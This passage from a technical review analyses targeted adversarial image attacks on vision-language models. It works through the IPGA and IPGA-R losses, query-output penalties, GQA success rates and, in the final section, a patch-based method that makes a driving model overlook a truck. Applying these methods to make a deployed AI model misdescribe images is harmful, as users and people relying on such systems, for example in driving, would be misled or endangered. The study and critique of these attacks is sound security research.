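The most direct inspection of BLIP-2's queries is in an appendix to *Slot-VLM* (2024), a paper on video models. It shows the attention of all 32 queries in all 12 heads for two images. The same query drew on different regions in different heads, and within a head, usually only a few queries took in most of the information. *Slot-VLM* reports "no obvious evidence" that different queries had learned separate meanings. The test was small, with only two images judged by eye, and the paper proposes a competing design. Its finding is compatible with the house and snowsuit examples, because the best of 32 queries for a word can land on the right object even if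 most queries correspond to no object.

A deeper limitation of attention maps is that they show which patches a query attended to, but not what information it gained. In the self-attention example above, a query gained a lot of information about clothing it had barely attended to. The encoder also mixes information between patches before the Q-Former reads them. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the visual vectors of Qwen and Gemma models and found information about the positions of objects spread over neighbouring background patches. A query that attends to bare background may therefore pick up information about the object beside it.

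Learned queries can focus very sharply when the task requires them to locate something, which captioning rarely does. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026) trained a Q-Former to locate objects from the internal vectors of a VLM. In some of the Q-Former's attention heads, each query put most of its weight on a single vector in a single layer.

### A softmax that makes queries compete

Another way to encourage separation is to apply the softmax across queries instead of across patches. In the example with three patches, each query's weights add up to 1, so A and B can both put 0.67 on the wall. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) introduced slot attention, in which each patch's weights add up to 1 across the queries (called slots). A's share of a patch can then rise only if B's falls. The wall's scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, so A gets 0.73 of the wall and B gets 0.27. A gets 0.12 of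 the snowsuit and B gets 0.88.

Chi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Slot-MLLM*, trained two versions of a 32-slot encoder starting from BLIP-2's weights, one with slot attention and one with ordinary cross-attention. They compared each version's attention maps with human-drawn outlines of objects in MS-COCO photographs. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.26 with slot attention and 0.21 with cross-attention. On another measure, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one, the scores were 0.20 and 0.14.

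So competition helps, but even slots designed to represent objects match them poorly in ordinary photographs. Doubling the number of slots to 64 reduced the second score to 0.11, apparently because the encoder began splitting single objects into pieces.

Chi and colleagues also ran a test that does not rely on maps, in which they replaced half of the 32 outputs with random ones and reconstructed the image from the result. The more unique content each output holds, the more this should damage the reconstruction. A measure of perceptual error rose by 29.6% with slot attention and by 27.9% without it. The gap is in the expected direction but small, which suggests that ordinary queries are not much more redundant than competing slots. However, the version without slot attention is similar to BLIP-2's Q-Former but not identical, because Chi and colleagues also trained it to reconstruct images.

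Together, these studies make it unlikely that each query stands for one object, but a fine-grained attack doesn't require that. It only needs some outputs to carry more information about the target than others do in the image under attack, as A did with the wall. Those outputs can differ from one image to the next. The maps of the house and the snowsuit are consistent with this weaker condition. None of these studies measured how often it holds, so attack results would have to show that.

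### How much location gets lost

A query output has no fixed place in the image, so its position in the language model's input sequence doesn't indicate which part of the image it represents. *Honeybee* (Cha, Kang and colleagues, 2023) linked this to poor results on spatial questions. In the paper's example, a resampler, a simpler projector that also uses learned queries, drew mostly on a man in the picture and very little on the meals, the cups and the people behind him.

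Yao and colleagues measured the loss by swapping projectors within one LLaVA-style model. A linear projector passed on all 576 patches, while the Q-Former and simple averaging of neighbouring patches each reduced them to 144 vectors.

| Projector | Vectors | Average on six spatial tasks | Finding a described object (RefCOCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 576 | 56.4 | 46.9 |
| Averaging neighbours | 144 | 56.0 | 43.4 |
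| Q-Former | 144 | 40.9 | 15.1 |

Averaging kept nearly everything with the same number of vectors, so compression alone doesn't explain the Q-Former's result. But this Q-Former was shortened to two attention layers and pre-trained on 558,000 image-text pairs, compared with 129 million images for BLIP-2. Yao and colleagues say the advantage they found applies when data and computing power are limited, and that the choice of projector tends to matter little otherwise.

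A newer test suggests that query-based projectors can perform well even with limited training data. In *MS-Resampler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained projectors with 144 queries on LLaVA's data, using the same image encoder. They argue that queries which attend to the whole image lose small details, and they add a term that favours patches near each query's assigned place. But when they widened the preferred area to nearly the whole image, the projector still reached 99.69% of the average score of the full 576-patch model. On GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, it scored 1.1 points below that model, whereas Yao and colleagues' Q-Former scored 7.9 points below its linear counterpart.

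The two experiments differ in language model training and projector details, so the gap has several possible causes. The 2026 benchmarks also don't include the task of finding a described object, where the earlier Q-Former did worst. Still, the very weak 2024 results are probably due more to one small Q-Former and its training than to learned queries in general.

### Projectors that keep the grid

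The main alternative to a query-based projector is the kind LLaVA uses, a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each patch feature separately. Its outputs keep the order of the patches, so output 40 corresponds to patch 40.

In *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish compressed projectors from uncompressed ones by how the number of outputs grows. A compressed projector, such as a Q-Former, produces a fixed number of outputs, while an uncompressed one produces a number proportional to the number of patches, even if it merges some of them. They argue that the compressed type is easier to attack. If an image doubles in width and height, 576 patches become 2,304. An MLP then produces 2,304 outputs, or 576 if it merges blocks of four, while a Q-Former with 32 queries still produces 32.

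That saving made learned queries popular. Cha and colleagues wrote in 2023 that recent models preferred them to linear projectors, and Alibaba's first Qwen-VL used a resampler. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL instead merge blocks of patches with a two-layer MLP, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes a merger of neighbouring patches in Qwen3.5 as well.

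This prominent family's switch suggests that projectors that keep the image grid have become the usual choice for general-purpose open models, though one family is limited evidence. *MS-Resampler* still described learned queries as widely adopted in June 2026, and they remain in use where a short, fixed output is valuable. For example, *Action QFormer* (2026) uses 16 learned queries to pass visual information to a robot's controller, and *Resolution Meets Reduction* (2026) compares learned queries with grid-based projectors for writing reports on 3D medical scans.

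The three models with a Q-Former that Cao and colleagues attacked (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) all date from 2023. In an attack on a current general-purpose model, the attacker is more likely to use a Q-Former to compute the noise than to find one in the target model.

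## How can an attack steer the queries that describe one object or attribute?

The Intermediate Projector Guided Attack (IPGA) produced the noise that made the brown house register as red. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) compute this noise on a surrogate made of an image encoder and a Q-Former in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance*, another version of the paper with the house. The attacker supplies a target text, such as "the house is red", and adjusts the noise until the query outputs fit that text better. The attacker doesn't outline the house or pick a query by hand, so any precision has to come from the losses, which use the target text to change some queries and not others.

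### Why the Q-Former stops after its first training stage

Cao and colleagues use an "intermediate" Q-Former, meaning one that has learned to match pictures with captions but hasn't yet been fitted to a language model. They expect noise computed on it to transfer better because it doesn't depend on any particular language model. The second training stage, which fits the Q-Former to a language model, does create such a dependence. Li and colleagues trained BLIP-2 for 250,000 steps in the first stage and 80,000 more in the second, using several language models from the OPT and FlanT5 families.

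The Q-Former is also a practical choice because its first training stage gives it three ways to measure how well an image fits a text, one for each training task, and none of them needs a large language model. The Q-Former has 188 million parameters, while the models under attack have between 7 and 72 billion.

Neither argument shows that the early Q-Former works better. Cao and colleagues claim that it improves success and transfer, but they report no comparison with a Q-Former that has completed the second stage.

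An earlier attack, *InstructTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), uses the Q-Former from InstructBLIP, which has already been through both training stages. It turns the target text into a picture with an image generator, then reduces the distance between the Q-Former's outputs for that picture and for the attacked image. Because InstructBLIP's query outputs depend on a question that the attacker doesn't know, InstructTA uses GPT-4 to generate a likely question and rephrase it several times.

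InstructTA combined with MF-it produced the target answer on BLIP-2 for 519 of 1,000 images, compared with 414 for MF-ii. Without MF-it, the count fell to 472, and without the rephrased questions as well, it fell to 324. So query outputs did better than MF-ii's global embedding when the attack used ten versions of the guessed question, but worse when it used only one. InstructTA also weakens Cao and colleagues' claim that earlier attacks largely overlooked the projector. The newer parts of IPGA are the early training stage and the losses built on it.

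Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploiting Shared Adversarial Features for Dynamic Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* that attacks on the projector transferred better between differently built models than attacks on the encoder did. This gives the general idea some independent support, but their attack was untargeted, so the result is only weak evidence about steering one attribute.

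InstructTA's distance loss works with a Q-Former from either training stage. Running it with each, on the same images and victim models, would isolate the effect of the training stage.

### The contrastive loss picks out single queries

Let $q_1, \dots, q_{32}$ be the query outputs for the attacked image, $e_{\text{tar}}$ the embedding of the target text and $e_{\text{clean}}$ the embedding of a text that describes the clean image. The first loss depends on the best match for each text:

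$$a = \max_i \cos(q_i, e_{\text{tar}}), \qquad b = \max_i \cos(q_i, e_{\text{clean}})$$

$$L_{\text{ITC}} = \gamma \max(b - a,\, 0) - a$$

The last term lowers the loss as the match with the target improves. The first term is a clipped penalty that applies only while the original text fits better than the target. Its weight γ is 1 in the experiments, so the loss equals $b - 2a$ at first and $-a$ once the target fits at least as well as the original text.

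The table shows four of the 32 queries for the house. The similarities are invented, but their scale is roughly what Cao and colleagues report for that photograph.

| Query | Similarity with "the house is red" | Similarity with "the house is brown" | Effect of the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.29 | Pulls it toward "red" |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.33 | Pushes it away from "brown" |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | None |
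| 28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | None |

Here $a$ is 0.18, from query 4, and $b$ is 0.33, from query 12, which makes the loss 0.15 − 0.18 = −0.03. The loss falls by 0.02 if query 4's similarity with "red" rises by 0.01, and by 0.01 if query 12's similarity with "brown" falls by 0.01. A small change to query 20 or 28 doesn't affect the loss. The attack finds the maximum again at every step, so if query 12 drops below 0.32, the attack starts lowering query 20's similarity instead.

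This is as narrow as IPGA gets, but the penalty ends as soon as "red" fits as well as "brown". If that happens at 0.32, queries 12 and 20 can both still match "the house is brown" at 0.32, and from then on the attack pushes only query 4. The repeated queries described earlier could therefore keep the old colour in the language model's input.

A query that the attack doesn't target can still change, because all 32 queries use the same altered patch features. Query 28 may change a lot without affecting the contrastive loss, which has no term for it.

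The effect of the penalty also depends on the text used for the clean image. With "the house is brown", the penalty works against the old colour, but with a caption of the whole scene, it also works against the boy and his snowsuit. In their captioning experiments, Cao and colleagues used BLIP-2's caption of the clean image, which is sensible when the aim is to replace everything. Those attacks were weakest at γ = 0 and generally strongest at γ = 1. Cao and colleagues kept γ = 1 for fine-grained attacks, where penalising the whole caption could damage details the attack should preserve.

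### The other two losses pull on every query

The generation loss uses the Q-Former's ability to write a caption from its query outputs. Let $A$ be the cross-entropy of the target text, a number that falls as the Q-Former becomes more likely to write that text, and let $B$ be the same for the original text. Then

$$L_{\text{ITG}} = A - \gamma \max(B - A,\, 0)$$

This loss resembles the contrastive loss but clips in the opposite direction. A lower cross-entropy means a more likely text, so the target is already more likely than the original when $B > A$. While the original text is more likely, the second term is zero and the loss is $A$. Once the target becomes more likely, the loss is $2A - B$ (with γ = 1), and the attack can keep lowering it by making the original text less likely.

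For example, the loss is 4 with $A = 4$ and $B = 2$, 1 with $A = 2$ and $B = 3$, and −2 with $A = 2$ and $B = 6$. Between the last two cases, the loss fell by 3 only because the original text became less likely, while the target became no more likely. That is a strange incentive for a fine-grained attack, especially if the original text describes more than the house. This penalty starts to apply at the point where the contrastive penalty stops.

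The matching loss reuses the small classifier $h$ from the matching task. Here $\tilde q_i(t)$ are the query outputs when the queries can also attend to the text $t$:

$$v(t) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} h(\tilde q_i(t)), \qquad L_{\text{ITM}} = \ell(v(t_{\text{tar}}), 1) + \gamma\, \ell(v(t_{\text{clean}}), 0)$$

The binary cross-entropy $\ell$ is low when the classifier accepts the target text (label 1) and rejects the original one (label 0). Each query's score has a weight of 1/32, so a query that mostly describes the sky counts as much as one that describes the house. Raising a single score by 3.2 has the same effect on $v$ as raising all 32 by 0.1, so the loss doesn't favour changing only one score.

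The matching loss also depends on query outputs $\tilde q_i(t)$ that BLIP-2's language model never receives, because BLIP-2 computes the query outputs it passes to the language model from the image alone. Noise that lowers this loss can affect the answer only because both sets of outputs depend on the same patch features.

IPGA adds the three losses with equal weights:

$$L_{\text{Q-Former}} = L_{\text{ITC}} + L_{\text{ITG}} + L_{\text{ITM}}$$

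Only the first singles out particular queries, so the attack is at best partly localized. In *QAVA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead pushed all 32 outputs of InstructBLIP's Q-Former as far as possible from their clean values. They computed the noise from ten random questions unrelated to the picture, then tested it with 50 other questions about each of 32 pictures. InstructBLIP's score on those questions fell from 78.0 to 44.9. Noise computed from a single random question lowered it to 45.7.

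QAVA is designed to disrupt every answer, so these figures don't predict how much IPGA will disrupt. But they show that targeting query outputs instead of a global embedding doesn't by itself make an attack narrow. Cao and colleagues apparently recognized this risk too, since they add a term to keep the less relevant queries from changing.

### A weight with two values

For attacks on the whole image, IPGA adds a loss on the encoder's global embedding. With $z(t)$ for the cosine similarity between that embedding and a text $t$, the encoder loss and the total are

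$$L_{\text{Encoder}} = \beta\, z(t_{\text{clean}}) - z(t_{\text{tar}}), \qquad L_{\text{IPGA}} = \alpha\, L_{\text{Q-Former}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{Encoder}}$$

The encoder loss is MF-it plus a term that pushes away from the original text, with β = 0.5. Cao and colleagues leave this loss out of the fine-grained attack because it acts on the whole scene.

The IPGA paper sets α = 1 in its method section to use only the Q-Former loss, which fits the formula. Its implementation section also describes the attack as using only that loss, but gives α = 0. In the formula, α = 0 removes the Q-Former loss and leaves the encoder loss, which is very close to one of the baselines that IPGA is supposed to beat. Only α = 1 can be right with this formula, so α = 0 is probably a slip or a sign that the weight runs in the opposite direction in the code.

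The discrepancy matters more for the global attack, for which the same implementation section gives α = 0.25. By the formula, this puts a quarter of the weight on the Q-Former loss and three quarters on the encoder loss. If α weights the encoder loss instead, the shares are reversed, so it is unclear which loss had the larger weight. Cao and colleagues tried 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and got the best result at 0.25, so a mixture beat either loss alone under both readings.

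Even if we knew the true weight, we could not fully determine how much each loss contributes. The encoder loss lies between −1.5 and 1.5, while the Q-Former loss is a cross-entropy and has no upper limit, so a quarter of the Q-Former loss could exceed three quarters of the encoder loss.

### Replacing the whole caption

Cao and colleagues first tested IPGA as a global attack. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, gave each a random MS-COCO caption as its target, and limited the noise to 8/255. Then they asked each victim model what the image contained.

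They used CLIP's text encoders to score each answer by its similarity to the target caption. Xie and colleagues object that this score doesn't show whether an attack succeeded, because a rise from 40% to 45% could mean that the answer has moved closer to the target or only that it has moved away from the original. They instead have GPT-4 give each answer 1 point if it matches the target, 0.5 if it matches neither the target nor the original, and 0 if the attack failed. Their formula then averages the points, which brings back some of the ambiguity, since an average of 0.8 over 1,000 answers could come from 600 to 800 full successes.

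The table gives the similarity scores that Cao and colleagues report, averaged over five text encoders. Higher is better for the attacker.

| Victim | Clean image | Best baseline | IPGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

IPGA scores highest on every model. Its gain is 0.04 to 0.06 on the three victim models with a Q-Former and 0.01 to 0.02 on the two without one. Attacks on the global embedding already covered most of the distance between a clean image and the target, so using the Q-Former is a useful but modest improvement for replacing a whole scene.

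The scores are hard to compare with those in other papers. Cao and colleagues report 0.69 for Chain of Attack on LLaVA, while Xie and colleagues, who invented the attack, got 0.46 on a LLaVA model of the same size, barely above the 0.44 for clean images. One likely reason is that Cao and colleagues gave every attack the victim's own image encoder as its surrogate, whereas Xie and colleagues used a different CLIP encoder.

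The projector may not explain IPGA's lead. SGHA-Attack, which Wang and colleagues compute on an encoder without any projector, reached a similarity of 0.83 on BLIP-2, the same as IPGA with the same perturbation limit of 8/255. On LLaVA-NeXT it reached only 0.57, but clean images also scored lower in that test, at 0.29 compared with 0.43 in IPGA's. MF-ii was the best baseline on LLaVA-NeXT in both papers. SGHA-Attack beat it by 0.18 and IPGA beat it by 0.01, although MF-ii was also weaker in the SGHA-Attack test. Wang and colleagues cite IPGA but did not run it, so neither paper compares the two directly. Still, these results suggest that better use of the encoder's own layers can help a global attack at least as much as adding a Q-Former.

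### Which of the three losses does the work?

Cao and colleagues tested the three Q-Former losses without the encoder loss on BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. All three losses contributed, and the generation loss mattered most.

That makes sense for captioning, because the generation loss favors noise that lets a text generator write the target from all 32 outputs together, and the victim's language model generates text in much the same way. The relative size of the gradients may also matter. Each attack step uses only the sign of the summed losses' gradient, so the loss with the largest gradient determines the direction for most pixel values. A cross-entropy over a whole sentence can easily have a larger gradient than a difference between two cosines.

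This is not encouraging for a fine-grained attack, because the most influential loss acts on every query, and the loss that selects single queries has less influence. But the ablation covers only whole-image captioning, where a change that spreads to other queries doesn't hurt the attack. The ranking could well be different when the attack has to change one colour and keep the rest of the answer the same.

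The captioning experiment can't show whether anything else in an image survives, because the target captions are unrelated to the photographs and answers are scored on similarity to those captions, with no credit for keeping part of the original. Mentioning the old scene can even lower the score. In one example, the target was a dog lying on a bed with a pillow, and GPT-4o described a colourful bench covered in mosaic tiles, with lights along its edges and a small dog curled up on its red cushion. Cao and colleagues present this as a successful global attack, which is partly right, but the bench almost certainly comes from the original photograph.

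## How are the other queries held in place, and how well does it work?

None of IPGA's three losses protects the boy, his snowsuit or the sky. For fine-grained attacks, Cao and colleagues therefore add Residual Query Alignment (RQA), which penalises changes to the query outputs that are least related to the target text. They call the resulting attack IPGA-R.

### A penalty on 29 of the 32 queries

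At every step, the attack ranks the attacked image's 32 query outputs by their cosine similarity with the target text. The top $k$ may change freely, and Cao and colleagues set $k$ to 3. The other 29 form the residual set $R$. The attack measures how far each of them has moved from the output of the same query for the clean image, and adds the squared distances to the loss:

$$L_{\text{res}} = \sum_{i \in R} \|q_i - q_i^{\text{clean}}\|_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{IPGA-R}} = L_{\text{Q-Former}} + \lambda L_{\text{res}}$$

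The weight λ is only 0.0001, but the penalty can still matter because it sums squared distances over 29 vectors of 768 numbers each. If each vector moves by a distance of 10, a typical change of about 0.36 per number, the penalty is 29 × 10² × 0.0001 = 0.29.

In the earlier example, the best match with "the house is red" started at 0.18 and the best match with "the house is brown" at 0.33. Raising the first to 0.36 lowers the contrastive loss by 0.33. The penalty for a drift of 10 in all the residual queries would cancel most of that reduction. But the generation loss can fall by a point or more, so the penalty is only a mild restraint on the attack as a whole.

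Because the distances are squared, small drifts add almost nothing to the penalty. If all 29 queries move by 1 instead of 10, the penalty is 0.0029. If the noise starts at zero, the penalty and its gradient are also zero, so the first step of IPGA-R is identical to the first step of IPGA. RQA starts pulling queries back only after the attack has moved them.

These numbers depend on which of BLIP-2's two versions of the query outputs the attack compares. Before comparing the outputs with a text, the code in MMPretrain, an open-source library that includes the model, passes them through one more layer and scales each to length 1. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so if the attack compares these scaled outputs, the penalty could never exceed 29 × 2² × 0.0001 ≈ 0.012, which is close to no penalty.

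Cao and colleagues don't specify which version they used. Their cosine formula divides by the length of each query output, which would be unnecessary if the outputs already had length 1. This and RQA's measurable effect both suggest the unscaled version.

### What the ranking can get wrong

In the earlier example, four queries had similarities of 0.18, 0.17, 0.15 and 0.04 to "the house is red". If no other query scores above 0.15, RQA frees the first three and restrains the fourth. The attacker wants this because the first three encode the brown house and the fourth has little to do with it.

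Suppose a fifth query also encodes the brown house and scores 0.14. It belongs to the residual set, so RQA pulls it toward its clean value, which encodes a brown house. The penalty then preserves the detail the attack is meant to change. This is a realistic worry because Yao and colleagues found near-identical queries in their own Q-Former.

The same study also offers some support for freeing only a few queries. When Yao and colleagues traced a caption about remote controls back through the model, the language model had drawn mainly on three of the 64 queries. If an answer usually depends on so few, three free queries could be enough to change it. (In that photograph, the three queries led the language model to the wrong part of the picture, so it is hardly a model case.)

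Ranking queries on the attacked image instead of the clean one creates another difficulty, because the noise affects which queries count as relevant. Suppose the noise accidentally raises a snowsuit query's score on "the house is red" to 0.19. That query is now free to change further, while the house query, at 0.15, drops out of the top three and RQA starts pulling it back toward brown. The loss can also jump, because a free query that has drifted by 20 adds 0.04 to the penalty as soon as it drops out of the top three.

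An attacker could avoid this by ranking the queries once, on the clean image, against "the house is brown", but the attack could not then start using a query that becomes useful later. Cao and colleagues report no comparison of the two approaches.

### What the penalty leaves unprotected

A free query can encode more than the target. *Slot-VLM* examined a Q-Former trained on video with eight queries per frame and describes each query as a mixture of features from different places, with each place usually contributing to a couple of queries. If one of the three free queries encodes both the house and the snow in front of it, RQA does nothing to preserve the snow.

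Self-attention also links the free queries to the residual ones, so changing the three free outputs tends to change the other 29. The attack has to find noise whose effects on those 29 roughly cancel out.

Comparing the number of values to hold steady with the number of pixel values available suggests that this is possible. The residual queries contain 29 × 768 = 22,272 numbers, while a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. If the outputs responded linearly to the pixels and the noise had no size limit, the attacker could hold all 22,272 numbers exactly and still have more than 128,000 independent ways to alter the image. Neither condition is true, so real noise can only approximate this. But the comparison explains why RQA doesn't confine the noise to the pixels of the house, since noise on the sky may keep the snowsuit query in place.

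Distance is also a crude measure of damage. A drift of 10 counts the same whether it turns the snowsuit into a dress or alters numbers that don't affect the language model's output.

The penalty applies to the surrogate's queries, not the victim's. BLIP-2's own Q-Former went through a second training stage, so its outputs for the same image differ somewhat from those that RQA holds steady. LLaVA has no queries, and the noise can change its patch features considerably while barely affecting the surrogate's 29 residual queries. RQA should therefore help more on models with a Q-Former than on models without one.

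### The brown house again

The photograph of the brown house shows most closely what RQA changes inside the surrogate. The best match with "red" rose from 0.18 to 0.3625 with plain IPGA and to 0.3561 with IPGA-R, so restraining 29 queries barely weakened the attack on this measure.

The similarity with "snowsuit" stayed stable under both attacks. This is a favorable result for IPGA, but it leaves no numerical evidence from this photograph that RQA was needed. RQA did improve the attention maps, where the attention of the query closest to "red" was more strictly confined to the house.

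Cao and colleagues take the sharper maps as a sign of finer control. The highest similarity between any query and "brown" after the attack would be a more direct check, because it would show whether any query still encodes the old colour. The published similarities cover only "red" and "snowsuit".

### Two questions about each image

To test actual answers, Cao and colleagues used *GQA* (2019), a dataset of 113,000 images and 22 million questions. A program generated the questions from lists of the objects in each picture, their attributes and their relations, and each question has one accepted answer.

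The dataset contains 1,065 triplets, each made of an image, a target question and an unrelated question. GPT-4o supplied a false answer to each target question, which became the target text. In one triplet, the target question is what the crate to the right of the apples is made of, the false answer is metal, and the unrelated question is whether there are ripe apples in the image. After the attack, MiniGPT-4 changed its answer about the crate from wood to metal but still answered that there were ripe apples.

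The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions that get the false answer. CleanACC is the share of unrelated questions that still get the right answer. All five victim models answered both the target and the unrelated question correctly on the clean image, so each starts with an ASR of 0% and a CleanACC of 100%. This design is sensible because any wrong answer to an unrelated question can then count as damage from the attack.

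Requiring correct answers from all five models selects for easy questions. In tests by Li and colleagues, versions of BLIP-2 answered between 34% and 45% of GQA questions correctly. If the two questions were independent, a model that is right 45% of the time would answer both correctly for only about a fifth of images, and here four other models had to do the same. The answers to such easy questions are probably harder to disturb than answers to ordinary ones, which would make every attack in the comparison look more precise than it is.

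Some right answers also depend little on the image. Hudson and Manning report in *GQA* that a simple network that never saw the images got 42.1% of the questions right, so a CleanACC of 60% is a worse result than it sounds.

A smaller problem could instead overstate the damage, since some of it may be only a change of wording. *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (2021) examined 600 GQA questions by hand and found that the dataset leaves out answers that mean nearly the same as the accepted one. About 3% of the questions in the balanced validation set, the part that Cao and colleagues used, were ambiguous.

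### The results on five open models

Each cell gives the ASR first and CleanACC second, in percent. Higher is better for the attacker on both.

| Victim | MF-it | MF-ii | Chain of Attack | IPGA | IPGA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 70.2 / 70.3 | 64.0 / 72.5 | 81.6 / 60.9 | 83.0 / 80.6 | 83.3 / 85.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 59.4 / 80.3 | 57.7 / 77.4 | 76.8 / 70.1 | 83.2 / 80.5 | 85.8 / 86.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 59.0 / 70.3 | 57.4 / 66.2 | 64.6 / 65.9 | 66.6 / 70.8 | 66.9 / 74.2 |
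| LLaVA | 47.0 / 74.6 | 46.1 / 71.0 | 61.2 / 64.6 | 66.3 / 74.7 | 65.4 / 76.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40.2 / 78.4 | 39.3 / 80.7 | 51.5 / 74.0 | 53.9 / 82.3 | 52.4 / 83.4 |

BLIP-2 allows the cleanest comparison, because Chain of Attack, IPGA and IPGA-R all succeed there in 82% to 83% of cases. Chain of Attack led to wrong answers on 416 of the 1,065 unrelated questions, IPGA on 207 and IPGA-R on 158. IPGA therefore causes about half as many of these errors as Chain of Attack, and adding RQA, as IPGA-R does, removes about a quarter of the rest.

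The gap between IPGA and Chain of Attack makes IPGA look somewhat better than it is, because Chain of Attack is designed to push the image away from the clean scene. Roughly as expected from this design, Chain of Attack has the highest ASR of the three older attacks in the table and the lowest CleanACC on every model.

MF-it is a more informative comparison because its CleanACC is within half a point of IPGA's on InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, although it attacks only the global embedding. Its ASR is 8 to 24 points lower. On these three models, the Q-Former losses therefore make the attack succeed more often without reducing the damage it does. That is still an advantage, since an attack can always preserve more by doing less, and one that did nothing would score 100% on CleanACC.

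Cao and colleagues also tried SU ("self-universality"), a 2023 attack that other researchers developed for image classifiers. SU looks for noise that works on crops of an image as well as on the whole, and it doesn't use query outputs. It preserved about as many unrelated answers as IPGA but produced the false answer less often, which fits the same pattern. Cao and colleagues claim only that IPGA has a higher CleanACC than the baselines "in most cases".

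IPGA-R does raise preservation above that level. It has the highest CleanACC on every model and a higher ASR than all three older attacks in the table. The extra computing time doesn't explain this, since IPGA-R takes 73 seconds per image, compared with 61 for IPGA and 94 for Chain of Attack.

On InstructBLIP, restraining the other queries even raised the ASR, from 83.2% to 85.8%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the victim model's Q-Former, which they think allows more precise targeting. I suspect a simpler reason also contributes: many target questions rely on the rest of the scene. For example, if the attack also makes the apples unrecognisable, the model can't answer that the crate to their right is metal.

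A correct answer to the unrelated question doesn't guarantee that the attack preserved the rest of the scene. In one illustration, IPGA-R changes LLaVA's answer about the colour of a car from black to red. The unrelated question is whether the image shows any small birds or dogs, and LLaVA answers no before and after the attack. But it also describes a large bird standing next to the car, which changes from a crane to an ostrich.

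### Which differences are larger than chance

Some of the leads in the table are small. On LLaVA-NeXT, IPGA-R beats Chain of Attack on ASR by 0.8 points (52.39% against 51.55%), which is nine images out of 1,065. It beats IPGA on CleanACC by 1.2 points (83.44% against 82.25%), or about 13 questions. Another 1,065 triplets from the same dataset would have given slightly different figures, so whether these leads would hold depends on how much the figures vary between samples.

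For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $p$ on $N$ questions:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many language models in pairs, each pair on the same questions. In many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models was close to what this formula gives for one of them. If the same holds for two attacks on one model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points for an ASR of 52% and 1.2 points for a CleanACC of 83%. By the usual standard, a lead should be about twice its standard error before we rule out chance. The lead in ASR is about half its standard error, and the lead in CleanACC is about equal to its standard error.

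The rule is only approximate here because IPGA and IPGA-R are closely related attacks. They may succeed and fail on mostly the same images, which would make the true error smaller. If IPGA-R preserved 13 answers that IPGA spoiled, and spoiled none that IPGA preserved, the standard error would be √13/1,065, or 0.3 points, and the lead would be convincing. If it preserved 80 and spoiled 67, the lead would be the same, but the standard error would be √147/1,065, or 1.1 points. Miller recommends reporting such question-by-question differences for this reason, but Cao and colleagues report only the totals.

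RQA raised CleanACC by 4.6 points on BLIP-2, 5.5 on InstructBLIP and 3.4 on MiniGPT-4, with standard errors between 1.1 and 1.4 points. By the same rule, those gains are very unlikely to be luck. On LLaVA the gain was 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.3, which is suggestive at best.

The clear improvements are on the three models with a Q-Former, as we would expect from a penalty on query outputs. All five tests showed a gain, which is some evidence that the penalty helps, but they share their questions and so are not independent.

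### How many queries should stay free?

Cao and colleagues tested BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 with $k$ set to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 free queries. CleanACC fell as $k$ grew, because RQA's penalty covered fewer queries, but it stayed above plain IPGA's throughout. This decline is the most persuasive evidence that the penalty is what preserves the untargeted content.

The effect on ASR is harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues write that ASR generally rises with $k$ but also that it peaks at 3, and these claims conflict because the range of $k$ runs to 9. They suggest that a moderate number of free queries concentrates the noise on the features that matter, but the peak could just as well be chance. When all 32 queries are free, the penalty disappears and IPGA-R becomes IPGA. On BLIP-2, the two methods differ by only three successes out of 1,065.

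These trials don't test whether it matters that the free queries are the ones ranked closest to the target text. Comparing RQA with attacks that free three random queries, or none, would test this. If random choices preserved as much and succeeded as often, RQA would be limiting change in general rather than selecting one object. The weight λ also needs a separate test, because it sets how strongly the attack trades success for preservation, and Cao and colleagues report results for only one value.

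## Can the same control be had without a query-based projector?

IPGA-R selects a few query outputs to alter and penalises changes to the others. An attacker can do the same one stage earlier, on the encoder's patch features, which exist in any VLM with a vision transformer, whether or not it has a Q-Former. Unlike queries, patches have a fixed place in the image, so an attacker can look for the ones that show the object.

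*ADVEDM* presents the most complete attack of this kind. One version removes an object from the model's description, and the other adds an object that isn't in the picture. Both need only the victim's image encoder and the text encoder trained with it.

### Removing an object

Suppose the attacker wants a driving model to overlook a truck. The attack compares every patch feature of the clean image with the text embedding of "truck" and marks the 20% of patches that match best (115 of 576). It then blacks out those patches in a copy of the image and runs the copy through the encoder. The copy's features show how the encoder represents those positions when they contain nothing.

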